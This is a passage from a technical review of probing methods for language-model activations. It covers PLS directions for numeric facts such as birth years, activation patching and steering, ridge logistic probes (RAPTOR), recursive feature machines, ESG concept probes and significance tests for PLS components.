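The edit covers five layers because later layers can partly undo a change made in only one. Heinzerling and Inui chose the edit's position with a rough search using birth year on Llama 2 7B, then kept that position for every property and model. Other properties might respond better to edits elsewhere.

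For Karl Popper, Llama 2 13B gives the correct year, 1902, when nobody edits its activations. Patching along four of the top six components produces these answers, with strengths rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Edit strength | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 | Component 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
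| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 | 1901 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 | 1906 |
| Spearman correlation, all strengths | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Component 5 gives the most orderly answers, although component 1 covaries most with the label. Pushing along component 1 moves the model's answer for Popper's birth year back to 1619 and then, at a strength of −0.8, forward again to 1888. Component 2 can make the answer later but never earlier. The first PLS weight vector contains everything that varies with birth year in the sample, so it isn't surprising that pushing along it changes more than the year.

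Spearman correlation measures only order, so even a series that includes 1619 can have a correlation of 0.91. Patching the top population component for Zittau, a German town, gives a correlation of 0.98, but the answers jump from 40,000 to 10 million at the first positive step in the paper's table and end at 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model defaults to numbers that are common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world. They note that the direction is apparently monotonic but not linear.

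Averaged over the 100 held-out entities, the correlation is 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude is at a disadvantage because it wraps around at 180 degrees.

Elevation has the lowest R² of the six properties but one of the highest patching scores, while population has a respectable R² and a low patching score. The two scores can differ because R² measures how well the direction accounts for differences between places, while patching tests only whether a push along the direction raises the answer. A direction that stood for "larger number" regardless of the question would be poor at distinguishing towns by elevation but would still pass the patching test.

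### Side effects on other properties

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether the directions are specific by patching along the direction for one property while asking the model about another. They did this for all pairs of properties, after adding three more, including the year a person's career began. Patching along the birth-year direction changes the stated year of death with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.84 for the stated year of birth.

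In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation is 0.65 for the property the patch is meant to change and 0.53 for the others, so the directions are barely specific at all. In Llama 2 13B, the averages are 0.85 and 0.58. (The paper gives the 0.85 with a spread of 0.07, which is hard to square with its own figures of 0.55 for longitude and 0.65 for population, so the averages are best treated as rough.)

They tentatively suggest that the smaller model has one shared scale from small to large, which it converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question, and that the larger model has more separate directions as well. This would also explain why elevation is easy to patch but hard to read.

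Some side effects are legitimate, however. If the patched model has Popper born in 2012, it should no longer give 1994 as the year of his death. Attributes of places can also be related. Places at high elevations tend to have fewer inhabitants, and latitude is correlated with population because most people live in the northern hemisphere. When patching one attribute changes the answer about another, the cause could therefore be a shared number scale, a probe that has mixed two correlated attributes, or a model that keeps its facts consistent. Patching alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, and separating the attributes within the probe requires a test that holds one of them fixed, such as a partial correlation.

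The Spearman correlation also doesn't measure the size of the side effects. A death year that rises steadily over the whole range of edits gets the same score whether it rises by two years or two centuries. An average of 0.58 means that the other answers often move in a consistent order, whether by a little or a lot.

### Comparing two birth years

So far the model only had to state a number. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* whether the model also uses the encoded number to answer comparison questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?"

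They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and began with 5,000 entities from Wikidata. They discarded entities whose birth year, death year or latitude the model got wrong, so the model's answer and the true value give the same label. From the remaining entities they built 5,000 yes-or-no comparisons, for which guessing would give 50% accuracy. With the best of ten wordings, the model answered about 75% of the comparisons correctly for births and deaths, but only 56% for latitudes.

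El-Shangiti and colleagues then kept the comparisons the model had answered correctly and fitted five-component PLS to the activation at the last token of each name. R² exceeded 0.8 for all three properties. The number can therefore be read from the activations at the names even when the question doesn't ask the model to state it.

For the causal test, they added a multiple of the first PLS component to the activation at the end of the second name only, in one layer at a time. They counted how often the answer flipped between yes and no and compared this with the count for a random direction. For births and deaths, the PLS direction flipped clearly more answers than the random one. The effect appeared only in about the first half of the layers and then fell to zero, probably because the relevant information from the name had already moved to later tokens.

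The birth-year result also held in Mistral 7B, where the effect peaked around layer 11, and in Qwen2.5 7B, where it peaked around layers 3 and 12. The effect was gone by about layer 16 in both models. The Qwen2.5 replication is less convincing because the model answered at most 58% of the comparisons correctly, and under 10% with four of the ten wordings.

For latitude, the PLS direction did little better than the random one. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's answers were near random, and a rough calculation supports them. If the model answers some questions reliably and the rest at random with even odds, an accuracy of 56% means that it answers 12% reliably. About four fifths of its correct latitude answers would then be right by chance, compared with a third for birth years. Keeping only correct answers doesn't remove the ones that are right by chance,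 and there is no reason for a random answer to depend on the encoded latitude. So although a probe reads latitude well, the model seems to make little use of it for this task.

The flips for births and deaths are good evidence that the direction matters to the answer, but weaker evidence that the model compares two years. Moving Messi's birth later should only turn a "no" into a "yes", but the measure also counts flips from "yes" to "no". A random direction is also a weak control. Quemy's experiment on GPT-2 showed that pushes of equal length can differ about fiftyfold in their effect on the output, so a PLS direction might flip more answers than a random one just because it overlaps with directions to which the output is sensitive. The size of the push also matters, and El-Shangiti and colleagues did not explore how their results depend on it.

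### One curve or several quantities

These experiments do not establish why PLS needs several components to predict one number. If an activation follows a curve as the year increases, its positions along different directions are different functions of the year. A linear probe then has to combine several of them to get a value that increases linearly with the year. The extra components would reflect the curve's shape rather than a second quantity.

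There is a theoretical reason to expect curves. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two years appear together in text depends mostly on how far apart they are. They prove that word embeddings learned from such text encode the years as waves. The first principal component varies slowly with the year, and each later one oscillates faster. They find similar shapes in the activations of large language models.

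The number of waves a probe needs depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls off with distance. Let x be the year, rescaled to run evenly from −1 to 1. In their formulas, when co-occurrence falls off very slowly, the first wave is close to sin(πx/2), which predicts x with an R² of 0.99. When it falls off very quickly, the first wave is close to sin(πx), which has an R² of 0.61, and adding the next two sine waves raises it to 0.76 and then 0.83. (The cosine waves in between are symmetric around the middle year, so they don't help.) A curve can therefore look like one dimension or many, and we can't tell from the number of components alone whether there is a curve.

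#### Compressed number scales

A curved or uneven scale could also come from the way models encode numbers in general. Psychologists have hypothesized that people represent numbers on a logarithmic number line, with small numbers further apart than large ones. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in six language models. They prompted the models to repeat numbers from groups around 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, then projected the activations onto a single direction.

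Their measure of spacing, β, is the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows. If the direction were an evenly spaced number line, each gap would be ten times the last and β would be 10. On a logarithmic scale, all gaps are equal and β is 1. They computed β both for the first principal component and for a one-component PLS fit:

| Model | β with principal component | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
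| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that PLS hides the compression because it fits its direction to the labels. They argue that the methods of Heinzerling and Inui and of El-Shangiti and colleagues may therefore detect order over a narrow range and miss the overall curvature. They also dispute how far a linear account can go. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025) argued for such an account, but AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that its linear probes did not recover exact values and became less precise for larger numbers.

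PLS stretches the scale because it picks a direction that sets the largest numbers apart. When the labels span several powers of ten, those numbers account for almost all of the labels' covariance with the activations. But in five of the six models β stays well below 10 even with PLS, so the scale is still compressed. For Mistral, the estimate is too uncertain to say (its standard deviation is 8.28). The two columns also come from different layers, so they differ in more than method. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first principal component barely orders the numbers (Spearman correlation 0.41), so its β means little.

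All of this is consistent with a monotonic representation, which requires the right order but not equal steps. Because populations span several powers of ten, a regression on the logarithm of the population would be a fairer test. A logarithmic scale doesn't fully explain the answers for Zittau, though. Equal steps on that scale would multiply the population by equal factors, but the first upward step in the table multiplies it by 250, while the whole downward range divides it by about three.

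A logarithmic scale would barely change the spacing of birth years. Between 1700 and 2000, each century spans only about 5% less of that scale than the century before, which corresponds to a β of 0.95. AlQuabeh and colleagues report a β of 0.50 when they fit PLS to the birth years of celebrities in Llama 3.1 8B, using four "equally sized" groups. If that means equal numbers of people, and most of the celebrities were born recently, the later groups lie closer together in time and β would fall below 1 even on a linear scale.

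Models may represent years on their own scale. *The Other Mind* (2025) compares how well probes in ten models recover different measures of distance between years. In early layers, the logarithmic distance between the numbers fits best. In deeper layers, distance measured from a reference year becomes stronger. The two end up about equally strong in the Llama models, while in the Qwen models the reference-year distance largely replaces the logarithmic one. A probe on a middle layer might therefore need components for both, though the two quantities would also form a curve because both are functions of the same year.

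#### The Manifold Probe

A more direct test is to check which functions of the year a linear probe can predict. Suppose activations moved along a straight line as the year rose, and nothing else in them depended on the year. A function uncorrelated with the year, such as one that peaks mid-period and falls off on both sides, would then have no covariance with the activations along any direction, and a probe for it would have a held-out R² of about zero. If the activations follow a curve instead, a linear probe can predict some of these functions.

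*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, a method built around this idea. It searches for the smooth function f of the year that a ridge-penalised linear probe can predict best, then for the best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For each function, it also estimates the direction along which the network encodes it, by regressing the activations on f. This direction is Xᵀf/n, the vector of covariances between the activations and f, which is also the first PLS weight vector for the label f before rescaling. Adding up the encoding directions, each multiplied by its function, gives a curve in activation space.

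Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half of them for training. The most readable function was very close to the year itself, which fits Heinzerling and Inui's picture of an ordered scale, but other functions were readable too. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, the top five functions roughly separate the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on the held-out works. This would not be possible if the activations represented years along a straight line.

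This is the best evidence that extra components can belong to one quantity, but the method assumes that the year is independent of everything else the activation encodes. Musical styles, for example, can violate this assumption because their popularity changes over time. If the model has a direction for disco, a function that peaks in the 1970s can be read from it even if the model encodes the year along a straight line. An apparent bend in the year curve could then be a different quantity that is common in one decade. Birth years have the same problem because professions and nationalities are unevenly spread over the centuries in any list of famous people.

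Modell also steered the model along the curve. For 1,400 held-out works, he added the curve's vector for a target year, multiplied by 100, to the activation at the end of the title. He then measured how often the model completed a sentence about the release date with a year within two years of the target. The edits worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 on. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except for targets in the 1950s. Heinzerling and Inui had suspected that editing along several components together would give finer control than their one-dimensional patches. Modell's experiment shows that a curve can steer the model, but he compares the results with unedited runs, not with pushes along a straight line, so it doesn't test whether a curve steers better than a line.

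The method needs far more data than PLS. Modell estimates that it might need tens of thousands of examples for modern models, and suggests first reducing the activations to their principal components when there are fewer. With 1,000 people, as in the birth-year experiment, this reduction would again risk discarding a concept that lies along low-variance directions.

A fitted curve also includes points between the sampled values, which the model may not use. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving an activation gradually between the averages for different temperatures or colours changes the model's descriptions smoothly. For days of the week, however, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) finds that seven separate states fit better than the continuous circle described in earlier work. The answers for Popper are compatible with either kind of encoding. Along component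 2 they stay at 1955 from a strength of 0.6 to 1.0, as separate states would predict, but a model that always gives its most probable answer would also produce such plateaus on a continuous scale.

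## Ridge probes trained on few labelled examples

Many concepts have only yes-or-no labels, such as whether a film review is positive or a headline is sarcastic. The usual probe for such labels is logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability. A ridge penalty controls how closely the probe fits a small sample, as the number of components does in PLS.

In *RAPTOR* (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe), Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this simple method works when the penalty is tuned for each model, layer and concept. They want to add the resulting direction to activations to steer the model, so they judge a probe by its accuracy, the compute it needs, and how much its direction changes when the training sample changes.

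### Weak and strong penalties

RAPTOR first standardises the activations by subtracting the mean of each entry and dividing by its standard deviation, sⱼ. With labels yᵢ of 1 and −1, it then minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is small when the scores w·xᵢ + b have the right signs and are far from zero. The second is the ridge penalty.

Without the penalty, the loss often has no minimum. If some w and b classify every training example correctly, doubling both always lowers the loss. For two examples at 1 and −1 with opposite labels, the loss is 0.31 at w = 1 and 0.0067 at w = 5, and it keeps falling as w grows. A penalty with λ = 0.01 puts the minimum at about w = 3.4, and λ = 1 puts it at 0.4. Classifiers that fit every training example are common with activations. For each of six concepts, Gao and colleagues looked in 28 layers for a linear classifier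 with no training errors, and found one in 152 of the 168 cases.

The penalty also affects the direction of w. When the two classes are separable, w turns towards the direction with the widest gap between them as λ approaches zero. Only the examples at the edge of the gap determine this direction, so removing a few of them can change it. When the classes overlap, w approaches the unpenalised fit instead.

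When λ is very large, w is so short that all examples get nearly the same score. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero then gives

w ≈ (1/λ)(n₊n₋/n²)(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average standardised activations of the two classes. This is the difference of means again, the direction that PLS finds first. Every example contributes to it, which makes it stable, but it ignores correlations between the entries.

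To apply the probe to the original activations, RAPTOR divides each entry of w by sⱼ. With a strong penalty, each entry of the rescaled vector is the difference of the original means divided by the variance sⱼ². This is the vector that discriminant analysis gives with all correlations set to zero, so it differs from the plain difference of means. It is meant for reading a concept, and the earlier example with overlapping directions showed that such a vector can be a poor choice for changing one.

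RAPTOR tries 100 penalties, from 10⁴/n down to 10⁻²/n, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. Because it tries the strongest penalty first and switches only if accuracy improves, it keeps the strongest of any that tie. This probably helps stability, although stability is not a selection criterion. RAPTOR then refits the probe on the training and validation examples together.

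### Accuracy on six concepts

Gao and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 32B), Gemma 7B, and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). They took the activation at the last token of each text and fitted a separate probe at every layer. They split the examples at random five times, each time using 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

The paper does not state how many examples each dataset has. For Cities, a set of true and false statements about cities, the RAPTOR accuracies are all multiples of 1/15 of a percentage point. That would fit 300 test statements per split, or about 1,500 statements in all.

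They compared RAPTOR with four other methods:

- Logistic regression with a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n, which is the default in the widely used scikit-learn library.
- The difference of means of the original activations, with the threshold halfway between the two means.
- Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which represents a concept as a distribution over directions.
- xRFM, a version of the recursive feature machine, which is a nonlinear predictor.

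The table gives the percentage of test examples classified correctly at the layer with the best validation accuracy, averaged over the six models:

| Dataset | RAPTOR | Fixed penalty | Difference of means | GCS | xRFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (true or false) | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| STSA (sentiment of film reviews) | 94.2 | 92.9 | 91.0 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 92.6 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
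| CounterFact (true or false) | 84.3 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 76.1 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 72.8 | 76.0 |
| Common (true or false) | 73.4 | 67.1 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 73.7 |

Tuning the penalty adds about six points on the two hardest datasets and nothing on Cities. The fixed penalty scores five points higher than the difference of means on Sarcasm but nearly three points lower on Common, so no single penalty suits every concept.

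The nonlinear method, xRFM, has no clear advantage over RAPTOR. Averaged over all six datasets, RAPTOR scores 86.6% and xRFM 86.4%, and the whole difference comes from CounterFact. That lead disappeared when Gao and colleagues kept all statements about the same subject on one side of the data split, with both methods scoring 85.8%.

Surprisingly, both methods did better on subjects absent from the training set. This may be because CounterFact has true and false statements about the same subject. In a random split, the training set can contain a test statement's counterpart with the opposite label, and a probe that responds partly to the subject would then be biased towards the wrong answer.

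RAPTOR was consistently faster than GCS and xRFM but slower than the fixed penalty and the difference of means, which need no search. With 100 penalties and one refit per layer, an 80-layer model needs 8,080 fits per concept. Each fit in the search starts from the previous solution, which saves time.

### How much the direction changes between samples

To measure stability, Gao and colleagues removed a random 20% of the training and validation examples, fitted the probe again, and repeated this 20 times. They then averaged the absolute cosine between all pairs of the resulting directions. They did this at every layer of three models for all six datasets, which gives 18 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the median of the layer averages next to the average accuracy:

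| Method | Accuracy at best layer (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| xRFM | 86.4 | 0.70 |
| Fixed penalty | 83.6 | 0.81 |
| RAPTOR | 86.6 | 0.90 |
| GCS | 84.9 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means | 82.7 | 0.99 |

The least accurate method is the most stable. But RAPTOR is more stable than the fixed penalty in 15 of the 18 combinations, so tuning for accuracy also improved stability.

These numbers look better than they are because any two runs share, on average, 80% of their examples. If the labels were random, the difference of means would be pure noise, but two runs would still have a cosine of about 0.8 because most of the noise would come from the shared examples. For the difference of means, a cosine of 0.99 therefore means that noise makes up about 5% of the direction's squared length. If the same calculation held for RAPTOR, its 0.90 would mean that about half of the squared length was noise.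 This is a rough guide, since the calculation is exact only for methods that average the examples.

The cosines also depend on the choice of coordinates. xRFM's directions are in standardised coordinates, while the others are in the original ones, where a few very large entries can dominate a vector and push its cosines towards 1 or −1. Taking the absolute value then hides any changes of sign. xRFM may therefore be less of an outlier than it appears in the table.

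### The Gaussian theory

Gao and colleagues explain the penalty's effect with a theoretical model in which the d entries of each activation are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. A "teacher" with a true direction v labels each activation at random, with a positive label more likely the further the activation lies along v. The "student" is a ridge logistic probe trained only on the activations and labels.

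The number of examples n and the number of coefficients d grow together, with the ratio δ = n/d fixed. Adding examples therefore also adds coefficients to estimate, so some noise always remains in the probe. In classical statistics, d stays fixed as n grows, so the noise eventually disappears.

The student's coefficient vector has a part of length α along v and a part of length τ at right angles to it, which is noise. As n and d grow, α and τ settle at fixed values that depend on three quantities: the ratio δ, the penalty λ, and how reliably the teacher's labels follow v. Gao and colleagues derive three equations that determine these values. The cosine between the student's direction and v is then

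α/√(α² + τ²)

and the cosine between two students trained on separate samples is approximately its square, α²/(α² + τ²).

For a given amount of label noise, accuracy also depends only on the ratio α/τ. With noise-free labels and α equal to τ, the probe has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction, a stability of 0.5 and an accuracy of 75%. If α is twice τ, these become 0.89, 0.8 and 85%. If the penalty is too weak, the probe fits chance patterns and τ is large. Too strong a penalty shrinks both α and τ, and their ratio approaches that of the difference of means, which may not be the best ratio. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as the penalty grows.

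Gao and colleagues tested the theory on real activations by varying the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The median Spearman correlation between the probe's accuracy and the prediction from the theory's formula was 0.86. This is weak support, partly because almost any theory would predict that more examples help. Each correlation covers only six sample sizes, and for each combination they report the penalty that gives the highest correlation. The formula also uses values estimated from the trained probe's own scores, so it does not predict accuracy from the sample size alone.

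Several of the assumptions fail for real activations. Their entries are correlated, and standardising them equalises their variances but does not remove the correlations. The labels may depend on more than one direction, and examples about the same subject are not independent.

Under the Gaussian model, the difference of means can be at most 63% accurate with 1,200 examples and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, even with perfect labels. But it reached 97.9% in Llama on Cities, which seems to provide about that many examples. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, and true and false statements evidently differ along some of them, so noise interferes much less.

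### Why accurate probes can disagree

In the Gaussian model, accuracy and stability always rise and fall together because both depend on α/τ. They may not do so in real activations, because different directions can give almost the same scores.

Suppose two entries of the activation have a correlation of 0.99. If one probe reads only the first entry and another reads only the second, their directions have a cosine of 0. But if the entries are jointly normal and both probes put the threshold at the mean, they agree on about 95% of examples. A small change in the sample could therefore change which entry a probe relies on without much effect on its accuracy. With thousands of correlated entries, there are many directions a probe could take with similar accuracy.

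A ridge penalty reduces the freedom to divide weight arbitrarily between nearly identical entries. If two such entries have a total weight of 1, the squared length is smallest when each has a weight of 0.5. It is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 when a single entry has all the weight. Probes trained on different samples therefore have similar directions.

A stable direction can still be wrong, because resampling can reveal noise but not a correlation that is present in every sample. In the earlier example with birth years and career starts, the difference of means would have a stability of 1 with a large enough sample, yet its cosine with the direction that encodes the birth year would be only 0.78.

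Gao and colleagues also steered a model with RAPTOR's directions. They chose each steering strength so that the probe's own probability reached 0.9999 or 0.0001. The 100% success rate on that measure is therefore not very informative. Separately, a language model rated the sentiment of texts written from neutral film prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with RAPTOR. These figures cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which all outputs were valid, and the test did not include the difference of means. The probe classifies the sentiment of film reviews with 94% accuracy, but steering with its direction only modestly changes what the model writes.

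### Recursive feature machines

xRFM was the least stable method in these tests, but its family of methods is popular for finding concepts from small samples. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied recursive feature machines (RFMs) to activations and described them as needing as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. An RFM repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of a new activation mainly from the training activations closest to it. The distance between activations x and z is √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), where M is a matrix that starts as the identity.
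2. At each training activation, compute the gradient g of the prediction, which is the direction in which a small move changes the prediction fastest.
3. Replace M by the average of ggᵀ over the training activations. This stretches distances along directions that affect the prediction and shrinks them along the others.

The concept vectors are the eigenvectors of the final M with the largest eigenvalues. If the predictor is linear with coefficients w, every gradient equals w, so the only concept vector points along w. An RFM is therefore useful mainly when the label depends on the activation nonlinearly or through several directions.

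With 64 prompts, the kernel regression has only 64 coefficients, one per prompt, so it is easy to fit. But its gradients are combinations of differences between activations, so every concept vector lies in the span of the 64 activations, like the shortest least squares solution.

Beaglehole and colleagues compared RFMs with linear probes on much larger samples. They used activations from Llama 3.1 8B on HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers with about 12,000 training examples. At the best single layer, logistic regression scored 92.8%, linear regression 92.0% and the RFM 91.6%. Combining all layers raised the scores to 93.5% for logistic regression and 93.8% for the RFM.

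The RFM did better when directions learned on that task were used to detect hallucinations in general. At the best single layer, it scored 82.0%, compared with 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. Combining layers nearly closed the gap between the nonlinear RFM and linear regression, as linear regression alone scored 84.0%, compared with 84.6% when an RFM supplied the directions.

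### Company reports with 100 to 1,000 labels

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) gives clearer evidence about small samples. It tests whether activations can be used to tell if a sentence from a company report or news article is about environmental, social or governance (ESG) matters. Experts labelled 2,000 sentences for each topic. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 14B, and Gemma 4 31B.

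The linear probe fits a ridge classifier at each layer, then combines the layer scores with logistic regression. The RFM method averages the cosine similarity between a sentence's activation and the concept vector over all layers, then applies a threshold chosen on validation data.

They trained both methods on the same 1,000 sentences and tested them on the same 500. They also trained the probe on random subsets of the training sentences and asked each model directly whether a sentence was about the topic. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models:

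| Topic | Probe, 100 labels | Probe, 250 labels | Probe, 1,000 labels | RFM vector, 1,000 labels | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 91.1 | 92.8 | 94.4 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| Social | 86.5 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| Governance | 81.3 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 |

With 1,000 labels, the linear probe beat the first RFM concept vector in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 4.3 points on average. The difference was statistically significant in five of them. With only 100 labels, the probe matched or beat the RFM vector trained on 1,000 labels in seven of the 12.

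The governance scores are less impressive than they look, because answering "no" every time would be right for 73% of the sentences. A random subset of 100 sentences contains about 27 positive examples. The ridge penalty was the same for all sample sizes, so relative to the data it was ten times as strong with 100 labels as with 1,000. Tuning it might improve the results for small samples.

The RFM does worse here than in the comparison with RAPTOR, and the scoring may explain why. Hazenoot and colleagues scored the RFM using only the direction it found and gave every layer equal weight, while their linear probe learned its layer weights. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a second predictor to combine the layers. The ESG results are therefore evidence against the RFM's direction as a simple measure of a concept, and weaker evidence against the whole method. The linear probe took a median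 of 43 minutes per model and topic, compared with 12 for the RFM, because cross-validation required many more fits.

Hazenoot and colleagues also tested whether methods trained only on yes-or-no labels give scores that reflect how much of a concept a text contains. They built paragraphs of ten sentences, of which zero to ten were about the topic. The Spearman correlation between the score and the number of relevant sentences was 0.82–0.93 for a linear probe on activations averaged over all tokens, and 0.41–0.83 for the average of five RFM vectors.

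Simpler baselines came close to the probes on some topics. Logistic regression on word and word-pair frequencies, without a language model, reached 85.6% on governance in cross-validation over all 2,000 sentences, compared with 86.3% for the best of the four models' probes. It trailed the best probe by 6.8 points on environmental sentences. Logistic regression on the output of a text-embedding model slightly beat the best probe on social sentences, 92.5% to 92.2%.

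The text around the sentence also had a large effect on accuracy. On governance, Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven versions, from the bare sentence to a question with a full definition of the topic. The choice of version changed accuracy by 7–9 points for the RFM vectors and 3–5 points for the linear probe at the last token. For some models, a better question improved accuracy as much as increasing the number of labels from 100 to 1,000.

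## Testing whether a component is signal or noise

PLS returns a component even when the labels are unrelated to the activations, because the first weight vector is proportional to Xᵀy, which is never zero in a finite sample. With few examples, the component also fits the training data well. If the d entries of an activation were independent with equal variance, one component would explain about d/(n + d) of the variance of random labels. With 1,000 people and 5,120 dimensions, that is an R² of 0.84. R² would be lower for real activations, which vary along far fewer directions.

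The shuffled labels in the Llama 2 experiments were an informal check for such chance fits. A significance test also sets how often pure noise will pass as signal. PLS users have had few good options. Scikit-learn has no test for PLS, and the maintainers of a popular R package warn that their own test is biased. When Lenartowicz and Plisiecki ran that test on samples of 40 without any signal, it gave a positive result 26% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They propose two replacements.

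### The best number of components is not the number of concepts

Analysts usually choose the number of components by testing how well each fit predicts held-out examples. In cross-validation, they average that score over several splits of the data, and a common rule picks the smallest number of components whose average score is within one standard error of the best. The chosen number may differ from the number of concepts present.

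Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tested that reading on 4,000 examples with 300 dimensions, using artificial labels that depended on a single direction plus noise. When the dimensions were independent, the rule usually chose two components. With GloVe word vectors, it usually chose five or six, although the labels still depended on only one direction. Because the GloVe dimensions are correlated, the first component needs more correction, as in the example with two correlated concepts. The corrections help, since the second component raised the held-out R² on GloVe by about 0.16.

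Choosing how many components to keep is also different from testing whether a component is signal. One dataset has human ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is) for 13,365 English words. The held-out R² is 0.601 with two components, 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four. A rule that favours small models selects two. Yet the p-values for the third and fourth components, which give the probability of a result at least this strong if the component carried no signal, are about 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹. They are so small because, with this many words, even a tiny improvement can be clearly distinguishable from noise.

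### The split-half test

The faster of the two tests works as follows:

1. Split the examples at random into two halves.
2. Fit PLS with one component to the first half.
3. Use it to predict the labels in the second half, and compute the correlation r between predictions and labels.
4. Convert r to z = arctanh(r), which is closer to normally distributed.
5. Repeat this for J random splits, usually 50, and compute the mean z̄ and standard deviation S of the results.

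The splits all reuse the same examples, and any two training halves have, on average, half their members in common. The formula for independent splits, S/√J, therefore does not give the standard error of z̄. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki use a correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003. It assumes that the results of any two splits have a correlation ρ equal to the share of examples held out, which is 0.5 here.

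The average of J results with variance σ² and correlation ρ has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). The spread among the splits, S², estimates only σ²(1 − ρ), because whatever all the splits have in common does not make them differ. Expressed through S², the variance of the average is S²(1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)). For half splits, the test statistic is therefore

t = z̄ / (S√(1/J + 1))

which the test compares with a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. With 50 splits, the correction makes the standard error about seven times as large. Without it, the test gave a positive result in about 40% of word-vector samples that had no signal.

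To test a second component, the analyst subtracts the first from the activations and the labels and repeats the procedure on what remains. Testing stops at the first component that fails. Each test can use the full 5% level because a false positive can occur only if the first noise component passes, which happens at most 5% of the time if the test is valid.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove this guarantee only for a simpler procedure with a single split, in which the training half determines all the components. When they applied this procedure to the valence ratings, the held-out correlations for five successive components were 0.74, 0.34, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.06, and all five passed. For repeated splits, they rely on simulations. After one genuine signal, a further component passed in 0–4.9% of samples, depending on the data.

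### Shuffling the labels

The t distribution is only an approximation, so the second test instead uses shuffled labels to estimate the distribution of z̄ without a signal. For each of B shuffles, it recomputes z̄ on the same J splits, using the same shuffled labels in every split. If k of the shuffles give a z̄ at least as high as the real labels do, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

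If the examples are independent draws and the labels are independent of the activations, every assignment of labels to activations is equally likely. A permutation test then gives a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, for any sample size and any distribution of the data. Several statements about the same subject would not be independent draws.

The guarantee also requires that, after each shuffle, the researcher repeat every step that used the labels. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tested supervised principal component analysis, which first keeps the 10% of columns that correlate most with the label. When they chose the columns once, using all the unshuffled labels, and ran a permutation test on only those columns, the test gave a positive result in over 90% of samples without a signal. A researcher who picks the best of 40 layers by its score would likewise have to pick again after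 every shuffle.

The permutation test is exact only for the first component, because subtracting a component uses the labels of all the examples. For later components, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend the single-split procedure, which also has a permutation form.

### When the fast test is safe

Their rule is to use the fast test only with at least 25 examples and a stable rank of at least 3, and otherwise to shuffle. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one,

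(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁²

computed after dividing each column by its standard deviation. It equals 1 divided by the first principal component's share of the variance, so a stable rank of 3 means that this component holds a third of the variance.

At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the first component holds 93.3% of the variance, so the stable rank would be 1.07, far too low for the fast test. At the embedding, the first component holds 5.0%, so the stable rank would be 20. These shares are for unstandardised activations, and standardising would raise the stable rank if a few very large entries caused the concentration. Even so, the permutation test is probably necessary for many layers of many language models.

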